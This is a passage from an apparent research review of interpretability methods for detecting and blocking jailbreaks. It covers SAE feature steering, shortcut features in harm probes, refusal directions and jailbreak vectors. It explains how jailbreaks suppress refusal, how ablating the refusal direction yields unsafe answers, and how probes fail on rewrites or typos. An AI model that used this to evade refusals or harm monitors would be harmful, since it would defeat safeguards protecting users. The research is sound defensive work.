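To find the shortcuts, Fomin measured how much each SAE feature's weight in the classifier depended on any single dataset. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

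$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If leaving out one dataset cuts a feature's weight from 2.0 to 0.06, the feature's retention is 0.03, even if its weight is stable when the other datasets are left out. Fomin classed features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 on Gemma. On Llama, raising the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the share of shortcuts from 14% to 56%.

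The table divides the 50 Llama features by retention and by how often they were active on malicious prompts relative to harmless ones.

| Retention | Less than 1.5 times as often | At least 1.5 times as often |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 (shortcut) | 8 | 6 |
| Above 0.5 (stable) | 13 | 23 |

The six shortcuts in the right-hand column are the most worrying for sparse selection because they separate the two classes well, so a ranking by average difference could easily select them. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out one dataset.

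However, low retention does not prove that a feature is irrelevant to harm. Six of the shortcuts depended on a dataset made up entirely of attempts to extract a password. A feature that correctly recognized such attempts would be a genuine signal, though useless against other attacks, and it would still lose its weight without that dataset. Retention can also miss a shortcut that several datasets share, because the remaining datasets still support its weight when one is removed.

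Deleting the shortcut features barely helped. On Llama, average AUC on the mixed datasets fell from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried similar information. On Gemma, accuracy rose by 0.7 points. Fomin therefore does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the drop on new datasets. Reading the activations at a different token gave more shortcut features (46% versus 30%) but a higher AUC (0.904 versus 0.867), so the number of shortcuts is a poor predictor of how well a classifier generalizes.

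When Fomin deleted the 16 directions in the dense activations that best predicted the source dataset, accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. Deleting the predictive directions improved detection by 21 points on one set of prompt injections but reduced it by 34 points on another. Signals of source and harm evidently overlap, which weakens the idea that a method can improve transfer simply by dropping whatever is peculiar to particular attacks, at least for detection.

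### Controlled rewrites

Retention shows that a classifier depends on a dataset, but not what the classifier learned from it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *False Sense of Security* by rewriting prompts. They trained dense probes on harmless instructions and one of two collections of harmful prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections.

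The probes' reported accuracy losses on other collections were 15 to 99 points, but the losses were much larger on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. On two new collections of harmful prompts, accuracy fell by 56 to 99 points, in one case to zero. On a new collection of harmless prompts, it fell by only 4 to 21 points. The probes mostly classified unfamiliar harmful prompts as harmless.

A language model rewrote each prompt by replacing its harmful content and keeping its structure, for example turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes should have classified these rewrites as harmless. Another rewrite kept the harmless meaning but changed the phrasing. The table gives percentage accuracy for AdvBench prompts.

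| Model | Original | Harmful content replaced | Replaced and rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The probes flagged about three-quarters of the harmless prompts that kept the original phrasing, but few of those with new phrasing. They also flagged 40–80% of harmless prompts that used alarming words, for example to ask about killing a Python process. On familiar data, even classifiers that only counted words and short phrases were right at least 84% of the time, and usually more than 95%.

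These results seem to contradict the near-perfect transfer of DeepMind's dense probe, but the training data were very different. Smith and colleagues included harmless tasks with alarming content, and Wang and colleagues did not. The measures differed too, since Wang and colleagues counted correct labels at a fixed threshold instead of measuring AUC.

Better training data reduces probes' reliance on vocabulary but does not eliminate it. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four models, using a collection of prompts in which harmful and harmless prompts contain the same alarming words. On held-out kinds of prompt from that collection, the probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, against 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the text. On prompts from another source, the probes' AUCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.84,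 and the text classifier's fell to 0.64.

At their default threshold, these probes flagged 59–81% of the harmful prompts from the new source and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. But they also flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

A probe can fail on altered text without relying on a shortcut. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added about three typos to each prompt. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, a dense probe's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, though its AUC fell by only about half a point. The typos strongly altered the activations at the affected tokens, but most of the effect disappeared within about ten tokens. Adding a short fixed text after the user's message and reading the activations there reduced the drop in detection rate from 12 points to 0.6. The probe's main problem was where it read the activations, and a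 different choice of features would probably not have fixed that.

### Two shortcuts found by inspection

Sparse features make it easier to see what a classifier has learned. While preparing their training data, Smith and colleagues looked at the features that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones. One of the best responded to question marks. It separated the two sets because the harmless requests included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. The researchers found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and standardized the data to remove them.

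The same difference may explain part of the collapse that Wang and colleagues saw, though nobody has tested this directly. One of their two harmful training collections is called ForbiddenQuestions, and they tested the probes on HarmBench, the collection of instructions that DeepMind had used. A probe that had learned to associate questions with harm would miss most of HarmBench. The probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions missed at least 92% of it, while those trained on the other collection missed 69–90%.

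Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature that responded to requests for academic formatting, such as a word limit or italic headings. Their bioweapons classifier treated it as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless. The feature was active in 10–15% of the examples in three synthetic datasets, and most of those examples were harmless. Text that activated the feature could also cause errors in the classifier and in a version trained on dense activations.

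The dense classifier had therefore learned much the same shortcut, but its weights did not show it in a readable form. Deleting the feature and retraining the sparse classifier lowered performance on most of the synthetic datasets but did not change it on human-written prompts. If the classifier had been tested only on data with the same shortcut, the deletion would have looked like a mistake.

This kind of inspection may not require an SAE. Smith and colleagues note that Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary dense probe.

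### Removing shortcuts by judgement

If a shortcut predicts the label perfectly in the training data, no statistical test on those data can distinguish it from the right signal, but a person who understands the task sometimes can. The SHIFT method in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses that judgment.

A classifier was trained on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data contained equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

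SHIFT starts by estimating how much each SAE feature affects the classifier's loss $m$ on a biography $x$. Setting the feature's strength $z_i$ to zero would change the loss by

$$m(x\mid z_i=0)-m(x)\approx -z_i\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

The approximation makes it practical to screen many features at once. Marks and colleagues made it more accurate by averaging the gradient over several steps. They found 67 influential features and read examples of text that activated each one. They judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including features that promoted words associated with women, and set all 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they trained the classifier further on the same biased data.

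The table gives accuracy in per cent. Gender accuracy should be near 50, and the worst group is the combination of gender and profession for which the classifier is least accurate.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
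| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The concept bottleneck, a competing method that doesn't use an SAE, classifies each biography using only its similarity to a list of concept vectors. Marks and colleagues also tried to apply SHIFT by hand to neurons, the model's own coordinates, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used balanced data to choose the 55 neurons that contributed most to gender, the result was much worse than SHIFT's.

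Choosing SAE features by human judgement also worked better than choosing the same number automatically. The automatic method removed the 55 features that contributed most to gender. It gave the same accuracy for professions, but its accuracy for the worst group was 13 points lower. This is surprising, since the automatic method used labels that the human judge did not have.

The case was easy because gender is a familiar concept with interpretable features. SHIFT was also not compared with dense methods that erase a labelled concept from the activations, because it is meant for situations without such labels. A defender against jailbreaks could easily label prompts by length or by whether they include a persona, so those methods would be a fair comparison.

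Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, applied a similar idea while changing the model's weights. They identified directions for unwanted concepts and projected them out of the activations during fine-tuning:

$$h\leftarrow h-UU^\top h$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the unwanted concepts. Training cannot use those directions, so it has to fit the data in some other way.

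One test of the method used models that give malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. The method cut these answers about tenfold without making the models worse at the training task. The directions came from principal components as well as SAE features, so readable directions can be useful without a sparse dictionary.

### An automatic test for removing shortcuts

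In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAE quality. They train a biased probe, for instance on data where gender correlates with profession, then zero the 5 to 500 SAE features most associated with the shortcut. The score measures how much the probe's accuracy on the intended label recovers. No one has to interpret the features, but the test needs labels for the shortcut.

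For most types of SAE, scores fell as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, even when the test removed more features. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that large dictionaries split a concept into many narrow features, so removing a few leaves much of the concept in place. Assogba and colleagues used dictionaries of at least that size, so a shortcut related to their wrappers could also be split across many features.

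This evidence is weak because the test is unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the benchmark, which Chanin had helped to write, using 35 SAEs trained on synthetic activations whose true features were known. When the test removed ten features, scores had a correlation of 0.65 with how well an SAE had recovered the true directions, but a perfect dictionary still scored below 11 of the 35 SAEs. When the test removed 500 features, the correlation was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to score worse.

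On a real language model, some SAEs scored lower as training progressed. Chanin recommends against using the test. The audit does not undermine SHIFT's results on biographies, which came from measuring accuracy directly, but it leaves little evidence about which SAEs isolate shortcuts best.

### What kind of selection CC-Delta performs

CC-Delta selects features automatically. Nobody reads the features before steering, and no labels mark the wrapper properties that a defence should ignore. In this respect it is more like the rankings that picked up question marks and academic formatting than like SHIFT.

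Pairing the prompts removes some shortcuts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same request, so the comparison can't pick up a difference in style between a harmful and a harmless collection. But one side has only plain requests and the other has only requests wrapped in other text, so a feature that responds only to the presence of surrounding text would separate the two sides perfectly. Similarly, when a dataset is entirely malicious, knowing that a prompt came from it reveals its label.

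Assogba and colleagues partly anticipated this with their 95% filter, which adds to the procedure a human judgement about how often a feature changes, not about what it represents.

The median in CC-Delta's score is closer to Fomin's retention, since both penalize signals that depend on a single source. But neither reliably detects a signal shared by several sources, such as the personas in most of the training wrappers.

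Human judgement would be hard to add at this stage. Someone applying SHIFT to the 25 highest-scoring features on Llama would probably delete nearly all of them based on their labels, even though steering with the selected features improved safety. SHIFT worked on biographies because the features were readable and the person judging them knew what a profession was. For jailbreaks, researchers would first need to know which internal changes make the model comply.

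## What jailbreaks share inside the model

The shared-cause explanation claims that different attacks make the same internal changes and that a few SAE features capture these changes. Steering experiments give good evidence that a single vector can reverse many kinds of jailbreak. It is less clear that those jailbreaks all work the same way, and least clear that individual SAE features are the causes.

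### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took the difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions in several chat models. They then removed this "refusal direction" from the activations at every layer and token:

$$h\leftarrow h-(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r$$

$\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length 1. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction made them refuse fewer and give unsafe answers, while adding the vector made them refuse harmless instructions. Both results come from interventions, so the direction influences refusal rather than just correlating with it.

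This does not show that jailbreaks share a cause. A successful jailbreak prevents refusal by definition, so if refusal depends on one direction, nearly every jailbreak will weaken that direction, however the jailbreak works. In the earlier example, the refusal direction could represent the outcome $Y$ rather than its cause, recognition of harm $H$. Steering it would stop many attacks, but it would also make the model refuse harmless requests, as in the broad-suppression explanation.

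Later work found more than one such direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole cones of directions that control refusal. A cone contains every combination of a few basic directions with non-negative weights:

$$v=a_1r_1+\dots+a_kr_k,\qquad a_i\ge 0$$

Two attacks could therefore both prevent refusal while acting on different parts of the cone.

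*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests too vague to answer and of tasks that the model cannot perform. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different kinds of refusal typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular.

Sampling noise doesn't explain these differences. Directions computed from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts had an average cosine of 0.96 with one computed from almost 20,000 prompts, which is an angle of about 16 degrees. With 2,020 prompts of each type, as many as CC-Delta has pairs, the same noise would put the direction only about 2 degrees off. This is further evidence against the noise-reduction explanation, although harmful and harmless prompts may differ more than plain and wrapped versions of the same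 request do.

The 11 directions differed mainly in how often they made Gemma refuse harmless prompts, and this was clear only at a lower strength. At that strength, Gemma refused 38–82% of harmless prompts, depending on the direction, and 91–99% of harmful ones. At full strength, it refused 93–100% of harmless prompts and 92–100% of harmful ones, so close to the maximum that the rates could not differ much between directions.

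Removing the directions revealed larger differences. The table shows the percentage of previously refused harmful prompts that each model stopped refusing, pooled across all 11 kinds.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety refusals | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Help with crimes | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

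Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds of refusal share a common component. The mixture worked best, which fits the idea that varied data help isolate what different cases share. However, the mixture included examples of every kind of refusal in the test, so its performance isn't evidence of transfer to a new kind. The low figures for single directions are hard to reconcile with the 2024 result, since the general safety direction was the closest to the original refusal direction. The choice of layer and prompts may matter more than either study suggests.

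### Recognizing harm without refusing

Inside the model, recognizing harm also seems to be separate from refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) found a direction for each. According to the summary in *Minionese*, the researchers took the harmfulness direction from the user's instruction and the refusal direction from the chat-format tokens after it. Intervening to add the harmfulness direction could lead models to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Adding the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of whether the instruction was harmful.

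A jailbreak can therefore attack either the recognition of harm or the refusal that would normally follow. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method that ties the model's harm and refusal directions together, reports that jailbreaks suppress one direction or the other before the model writes its first token. Different classes of attack also occupy separate regions on a plot of the two directions. These positions are correlational evidence, since they don't show that an attack's position makes it succeed.

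If this is right, jailbreaks have at least two causes, each shared by some attacks. Restoring recognition of harm might still stop attacks on refusal itself, but only by offsetting their effect, as in the earlier example of a direct attack on $Y$.

### Stopping one jailbreak with another's vector

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for a common mechanism. It covers seven models and 26 types of jailbreak, expanding on preliminary work from 2024 that covered only Vicuna 13B, an early open chat model.

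For each effective jailbreak type, Ball and colleagues computed the average difference in activations between jailbroken and plain versions of 282 harmful requests, at the last token of the instruction. They subtracted this vector at every token while the model answered jailbreaks of that type and others. Every test prompt was a jailbreak that had already succeeded, so the success rate without steering was 100%. The table gives the average percentage that still succeeded with steering on the four most vulnerable models.

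| Model | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without harmfulness | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |

Vectors from one type of jailbreak also worked against dissimilar types. On Qwen and the two Vicuna models, a vector from suffixes optimized separately for each prompt stopped every jailbreak in the test, including personas. On MPT, a vector from a single suffix used for every prompt stopped all but 1.8% of jailbreaks. On three Llama models, where few jailbreaks had worked to begin with, average success fell to between 0% and 14%. Adding jailbreak vectors, by contrast, made models answer harmful requests that they had refused.

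Ball and colleagues tested what the vectors had in common by removing their component along a harmfulness direction (middle column of the table). On Qwen and the Vicuna models, the vectors became much less effective but still did better than random ones, so suppressing recognition of harm seems to be a major shared mechanism on these models. On MPT, the removal made almost no difference, so something else must have been responsible there.

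Cosine similarity between jailbreak vectors is, on its own, poor evidence of a shared cause. The jailbreak vectors for each model had average cosines of 0.49 to 0.66 with one another, and removing harmfulness reduced these only slightly, so most of the similarity came from something other than what made the vectors transfer. It could partly come from the extra text around the request. Two control vectors, one for happiness and one for translation into Italian, were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors, but neither involves extra text of this kind, so they don't rule out that explanation.

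How much a jailbreak suppressed harmfulness didn't closely track its success either. The Evil Confidant persona succeeded on 96% of requests to Qwen, yet it reduced harmfulness relatively little. This comparison is correlational, and the attacks differ in many other ways, but it suggests that jailbreaks don't work only by suppressing harmfulness.

All these vectors are dense, and each comes from one type of attack, so their success counts against the idea that dense steering transfers badly because it retains details of the training attacks. The results may differ from those of CC-Delta's dense baseline because Assogba and colleagues averaged over the whole prompt, including the wrapper's own words, while Ball and colleagues used only the last token of the instruction. If so, this supports the selection-procedure explanation.

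But broad suppression may also have contributed. Subtracting the vectors lowered MMLU scores by as much as 16 points on Qwen, where almost no jailbreak still worked. The losses were up to 5 points on the Llama models and 2.8 on the others. MMLU doesn't test whether the steered models would refuse harmless requests. So the experiment shows that subtracting one vector stops many attacks, but not how selective the effect is.

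### Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

Kirch and colleagues argue that different jailbreaks exploit different features. Their dataset contains 10,800 jailbreak attempts, made with 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests. They trained probes on five models to predict from the last token of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. On new examples of attack methods seen in training, accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two.

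They then took the ten most successful attacks and held out one at a time. Mean accuracy on the held-out attack was typically under 70%, and often worse than random guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without explicit safety training, where the probes transferred better. Non-linear probes had the same difficulty as linear ones, so linearity alone doesn't explain the failure.

These results are correlational, and they would be possible even if all the attacks shared a mechanism. Attack methods differ greatly in how often they work. On the Mistral model, the AIM persona succeeded more than 90% of the time, compared with a median of 26% over all methods. A probe can therefore predict success well just by recognizing the method. Suppose half the prompts use an attack that works 90% of the time and half use one that works 10% of the time. A probe that only tells the two attacks apart will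 be right 90% of the time, but it will have no basis for predicting whether a third attack works.

Removing this shortcut would require balancing successes and failures within each attack, not just over the whole dataset. A badly placed threshold could also cause some of the errors on new attacks.

Kirch and colleagues tested whether the probes had found causes by using them to steer the model. With a linear probe, they added its weights to the activation or subtracted them. With a non-linear probe, they moved the activation in small steps until the probe's output approached a chosen value. The non-linear probes worked best and could nearly double the rate of harmful answers. As a defence, they beat a simple form of safety fine-tuning, with little change in MMLU scores.

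This shows that the probes found something that influences compliance. But the test used 100 plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks from different families, so it doesn't show that different attacks depend on different causes. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have missed universal features.

These findings are compatible with the successful transfer of jailbreak vectors. A probe has to distinguish attempts that succeed from attempts that fail, which may depend on details of the request and the attack. A steering vector only has to push the model hard enough towards refusal, whatever those details are. So a vector's transfer is weaker evidence for a common mechanism than it first appears, and a probe's failure to transfer is also weaker evidence against one.

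### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

An alternative is to ask what would have stopped a particular jailbreak. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) introduces a method for this called LOCA. Given a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers, LOCA searches for the fewest changes to the activations from the jailbroken version that would restore refusal.

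The two prompts usually have different lengths, so LOCA stretches or shortens the sequence of activations from the plain request until it matches the jailbreak. Each possible change replaces the activation at one token, along one SAE direction, with the corresponding value from the plain request. For token $i$ and direction $v$, LOCA estimates the effect as

$$\big[\nabla_{h_i}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{plain}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{jailbreak}})\cdot v\big]\;\big[(h_i^{\text{plain}}-h_i)\cdot v\big]$$

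The KL divergence measures how much the model's predictions for the first token of its answer differ between the two prompts. The gradient shows how sensitive this divergence is to a change along $v$, and the other factor is the size of the change. LOCA makes the change with the most negative estimate, which should reduce the divergence most, then recomputes the estimates and repeats.

On Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA needed six to eight changes in an early layer on average. Two earlier methods, which also use SAE directions, generally failed even after 20 changes. On Gemma-3-27B, LOCA needed about nine changes in layers from the 36th onwards.

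Its advantage came from choosing changes separately for each token and updating the estimates after each one. When Kumar and Ahuja removed these two steps, performance on Gemma-2-2B fell. The SAE was the same in each version, so the drop is more evidence that the selection procedure matters.

In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's instruction, but by the middle layers it tended to change punctuation and the chat-format tokens that follow the instruction. Attacks with different wording could therefore converge on a few token positions by the middle layers, which would make a common mechanism easier to find there.

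In one example, a "Developer Mode" prompt got Llama to explain how to acquire firearms illegally. LOCA restored refusal with two changes in layer 11, strengthening a feature that responds to harmful requests and weakening one that responds to harmless programming requests. These changes plausibly explain why the jailbreak worked. In layer 3, however, LOCA needed five changes, and the one that finally produced a refusal strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that they misinterpreted that feature.

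LOCA provides evidence that intervening on a small number of SAE directions can reverse a particular jailbreak, but this doesn't show that the same directions would work on another. Kumar and Ahuja designed the method because they expected attacks to differ, and each explanation it produces covers a single prompt. The shared-cause explanation also requires the same features to recur across attack families.

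With a 200-token prompt and a dictionary of 131,072 features, LOCA can choose from about 26 million possible changes, so it might find an efficient way to trigger refusal that has little to do with how the jailbreak worked. Using only values from the plain request limits this risk but doesn't remove it. Success is also measured mainly by whether the first token matches that of the original refusal, and Kumar and Ahuja found cases where this proxy failed.

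### Similar models and similar suffixes

Jailbreaks often transfer from one model to another, which might suggest that they exploit something basic about how models represent text. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this on 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 attacks to 313 harmful requests, gave each model the resulting 10,329 prompts, and graded ten of its answers to each.

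The study compared pairs of models by finding the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts in each model's activations. The similarity score is the number of neighbour links the two models share, divided by the number found in either. No highly similar pair had weak jailbreak transfer. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, transfer rose fairly steadily with similarity. This part of the study is correlational.

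Angell and colleagues then increased the similarity directly. They trained a student model to imitate a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and included the student's own refusals of harmful requests to preserve its safety training. In one student-teacher pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that worked on the student, both existing prompts and new suffixes optimized against it, became more likely to work on the teacher. The same happened with two other pairs.

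Because the training examples included no harmful answers from the teacher, this intervention suggests that many jailbreaks exploit features of a model's ordinary representations, though imitation may have changed more than the similarity score. But the study concerns the same attack on two models, while the shared-cause explanation concerns different attacks on the same model. Two similar models could share ten unrelated weaknesses, and a defence that repaired one would leave the other nine.

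Saiyed and colleagues, whose SAE insertion made suffix attacks less effective, also compared suffixes optimized against different models by listing the most active features for each. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average was 0.36 between suffixes and 0.09 between suffixes and random text. For lists of equal length, suffixes therefore shared about 53% of their top features with each other and 17% with random text.

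Saiyed and colleagues conclude that suffix attacks converge on a shared set of features. But optimized suffixes also look alike, because they are all strings of 20 tokens that rarely occur together, often with odd punctuation and word fragments. Features that respond to strange text would raise the overlap even if they had no effect on refusal.

The comparison with random text shows that jailbreak suffixes resemble each other more than they resemble the random text, but two samples of random text might also resemble each other. Failed suffixes would be a more informative comparison because they look just as strange. If they shared the same features, the overlap would explain little about why the successful ones work.

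Poor transfer between models also suggests that the common features aren't enough to cause a jailbreak. Suffixes from one unmodified model had a median success rate of 8.75% on another, compared with about 26% for harmful requests with no suffix in the main experiment, though the two tests may have used different requests. The overlap in features is correlational evidence, and the odd text the suffixes share explains it at least as well as a shared mechanism does.

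### SAE features as causes

Even if attacks share internal changes, the features that researchers select may not correspond to them. The most favourable evidence comes from amplifying features. For each kind of refusal, Joad and colleagues found the ten SAE features that were active more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and averaged their directions. Adding this average to the activations made Gemma refuse 71–100% of harmful prompts and 65–100% of harmless ones, depending on the kind of refusal. Randomly chosen features had much weaker effects. The selected features therefore influence refusal, but not very selectively.

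Joad and colleagues also report a large shared core. They ranked all 16,384 features by the same difference in activity and kept the top 1,000 for each kind of refusal. Of these, 893 features were on all 11 lists at layer 20. That is a surprisingly large overlap for directions with cosines of around 0.5, and ties could explain part of it. An SAE has few active features at any one token. If fewer than 1,000 features were more active on the refused prompts, features with a difference of zero would fill the remaining places, and any fixed rule for breaking ties would tend to pick the same ones each time. The overlap is also between types of refusal, not between attack families.

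The features didn't have fixed meanings either. An automatic labelling system described one feature as detecting harmful public messages when given examples from all the datasets, but as detecting unsupported media when given only requests that the model lacked the ability to fulfil. A shift in such a feature could mean different things under different attacks.

**Feature absorption**, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one, can make a feature misleading even if its label is accurate. The penalty in SAE training encourages absorption. Let $g$ and $s$ be orthogonal unit vectors representing harm in general and weapons, so that a weapons request has the activation $g+s$. Using separate features incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$, while a single feature with direction $g+s$ reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of only $\sqrt2\,\lambda\approx1.41\lambda$.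 As long as weapons requests are always harmful, training favours the merged feature. The general harm feature is then inactive on weapons requests, even though the model represents them as harmful.

Now suppose a jailbreak lowers harm from 1 to 0.4 without changing weapons. If the dictionary contains only $g$ and $g+s$, the best fit is the merged feature at a strength of 0.7. A defender would see a drop of 0.3 and add back $0.3g+0.3s$. Although the merged feature includes the causal harm signal, steering it restores only half of what was lost and adds a weapons signal that was never missing. The rest of the change is in the reconstruction error.

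If feature splitting gives a large dictionary separate features for weapons, fraud and malware, a rule like CC-Delta's median could discard all of them, even if each one causes refusal for its own type of request.

Deletion tests can also miss a feature's role when features are redundant. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues (2026) on "hydra" features for refusal, which stay inactive until earlier features have been suppressed. If one feature takes over when another is deleted, deleting either one alone may change nothing.

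The features also depend on the random weights that SAE training starts from, so different seeds can produce different dictionaries from the same activations. One dictionary might represent recognition of harm with the direction $(1,0)$, while another has two features, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, that each mix it with something else. A defender could build the vector $(2,0)$ from either dictionary. But in the second, neither feature alone represents recognition of harm, and steering only one would have a side effect. Differences between seeds therefore weaken claims about individual features more than claims about the complete steering vector.

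Small changes to the input can also manipulate SAE features, according to a 2025 study by Li and colleagues that Saiyed and colleagues cite. This can happen partly because many SAEs set a feature to zero when its input is below a threshold. If the threshold is 10, a fall in the input from 10.1 to 9.9 changes the feature's strength from 10.1 to zero. A wrapper could therefore appear to switch off a feature when the underlying activation had hardly changed. Many of CC-Delta's top features on Llama had strengths of about 11 on plain requests and were inactive in jailbreaks, so it would help to know how close they were to a threshold.

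Finally, a large dictionary can produce a useful vector even if none of its features means anything. Suppose we have any target direction in a 4,096-dimensional space and 131,072 random directions, as many as a large SAE for Llama has features. We pick the random directions best aligned with the target, reverse their signs where necessary, and add them with equal weights. The expected results are approximately as follows.

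| Random directions added | Cosine with the target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.49 |
| 500 | 0.74 |

Two unrelated directions in this space typically have a cosine below 0.02 in absolute value, so 100 meaningless directions can recover a good part of the target. A real defender doesn't know the target and would do worse, but the calculation shows why a random dictionary is an important control. Joad and colleagues ran a different test, because their random features came from a trained dictionary and weren't selected for their relation to refusal. A fair comparison would apply the whole selection procedure to random directions.

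How much we can learn from a successful defence depends on how many features it steers. If steering one feature, or ten, blocks many new attacks without much damage, those features probably have some connection to refusal. CC-Delta often needed tens to hundreds of features, and success with that many is better evidence that the combined vector points in a useful direction than that each selected feature is a cause.

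## Experiments that would separate the explanations

The experiments in the table would help show which of the five explanations is right, because the explanations predict different results. Another successful defence would not, since a vector built from a hundred features could block new jailbreaks under any of them. All the experiments are proposals, although Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) ran similar context and mediation tests in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. "Transfer" means safety on an attack family absent from the training data.

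| Experiment | Shared cause | Noise reduction | Selection procedure | Similar attacks | Broad suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis: same selection rule in SAEs and other bases | SAEs transfer best | SAEs lead only when pairs are few | All bases transfer about equally | Even an unselected dense vector transfers | No basis leads once harmless refusals are equal |
| Context: harmless text around the same requests | Useful features shift much less than in jailbreaks | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Useful features also shift if the text gives instructions |
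| Invariance: shared against attack-specific features | Shared features transfer better | Equal, if equally noisy | Shared features transfer better in every basis | Features from the most similar family do as well | Equal once harmless refusals are equal |
| More families, same number of pairs | Transfer improves | No change | Transfer improves in every basis | Improves only if an added family resembles the left-out one | No change |
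| More pairs, same families | Little change | Dense steering catches up | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Mediation: restore the features under an unseen jailbreak | Much of the lost refusal returns | No prediction | No prediction | Refusal returns only for attacks close to the training ones | Much less refusal returns than with steering |
| Harmless role-play and persuasion | Few new refusals | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Refusals rise almost as much as for harmful requests |

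### The same selection rule in other bases

In their ablations of CC-Delta, Assogba and colleagues never applied the full selection rule in a dense basis. A fairer comparison would apply the rule to the same matched pairs in SAEs trained from several random seeds, principal components, neurons (the model's own coordinates) and random dictionaries. CC-Delta amounts to adding one fixed vector, so researchers can scale the vector from each basis to the same length.

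The 95% filter would discard every principal component and neuron, so those must be tested without it. Because Assogba and colleagues report that CC-Delta works less well without the filter, the experiment should test the SAE both with and without it. If the SAE beats the principal components only with the filter, its advantage comes from the filter.

The experiment should also try the same number of settings for each basis. For three of their models, Assogba and colleagues picked the layer where CC-Delta did best on validation data, then used that layer for dense steering too. A fair number might be 60 settings per basis, combining three layers, five feature counts and four strengths. The unselected dense vector has no feature count, so it would get 20 strengths at each layer. Every method should add back whatever its basis fails to reconstruct, because Saiyed and colleagues showed that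 discarding an SAE's error is enough to weaken some jailbreaks.

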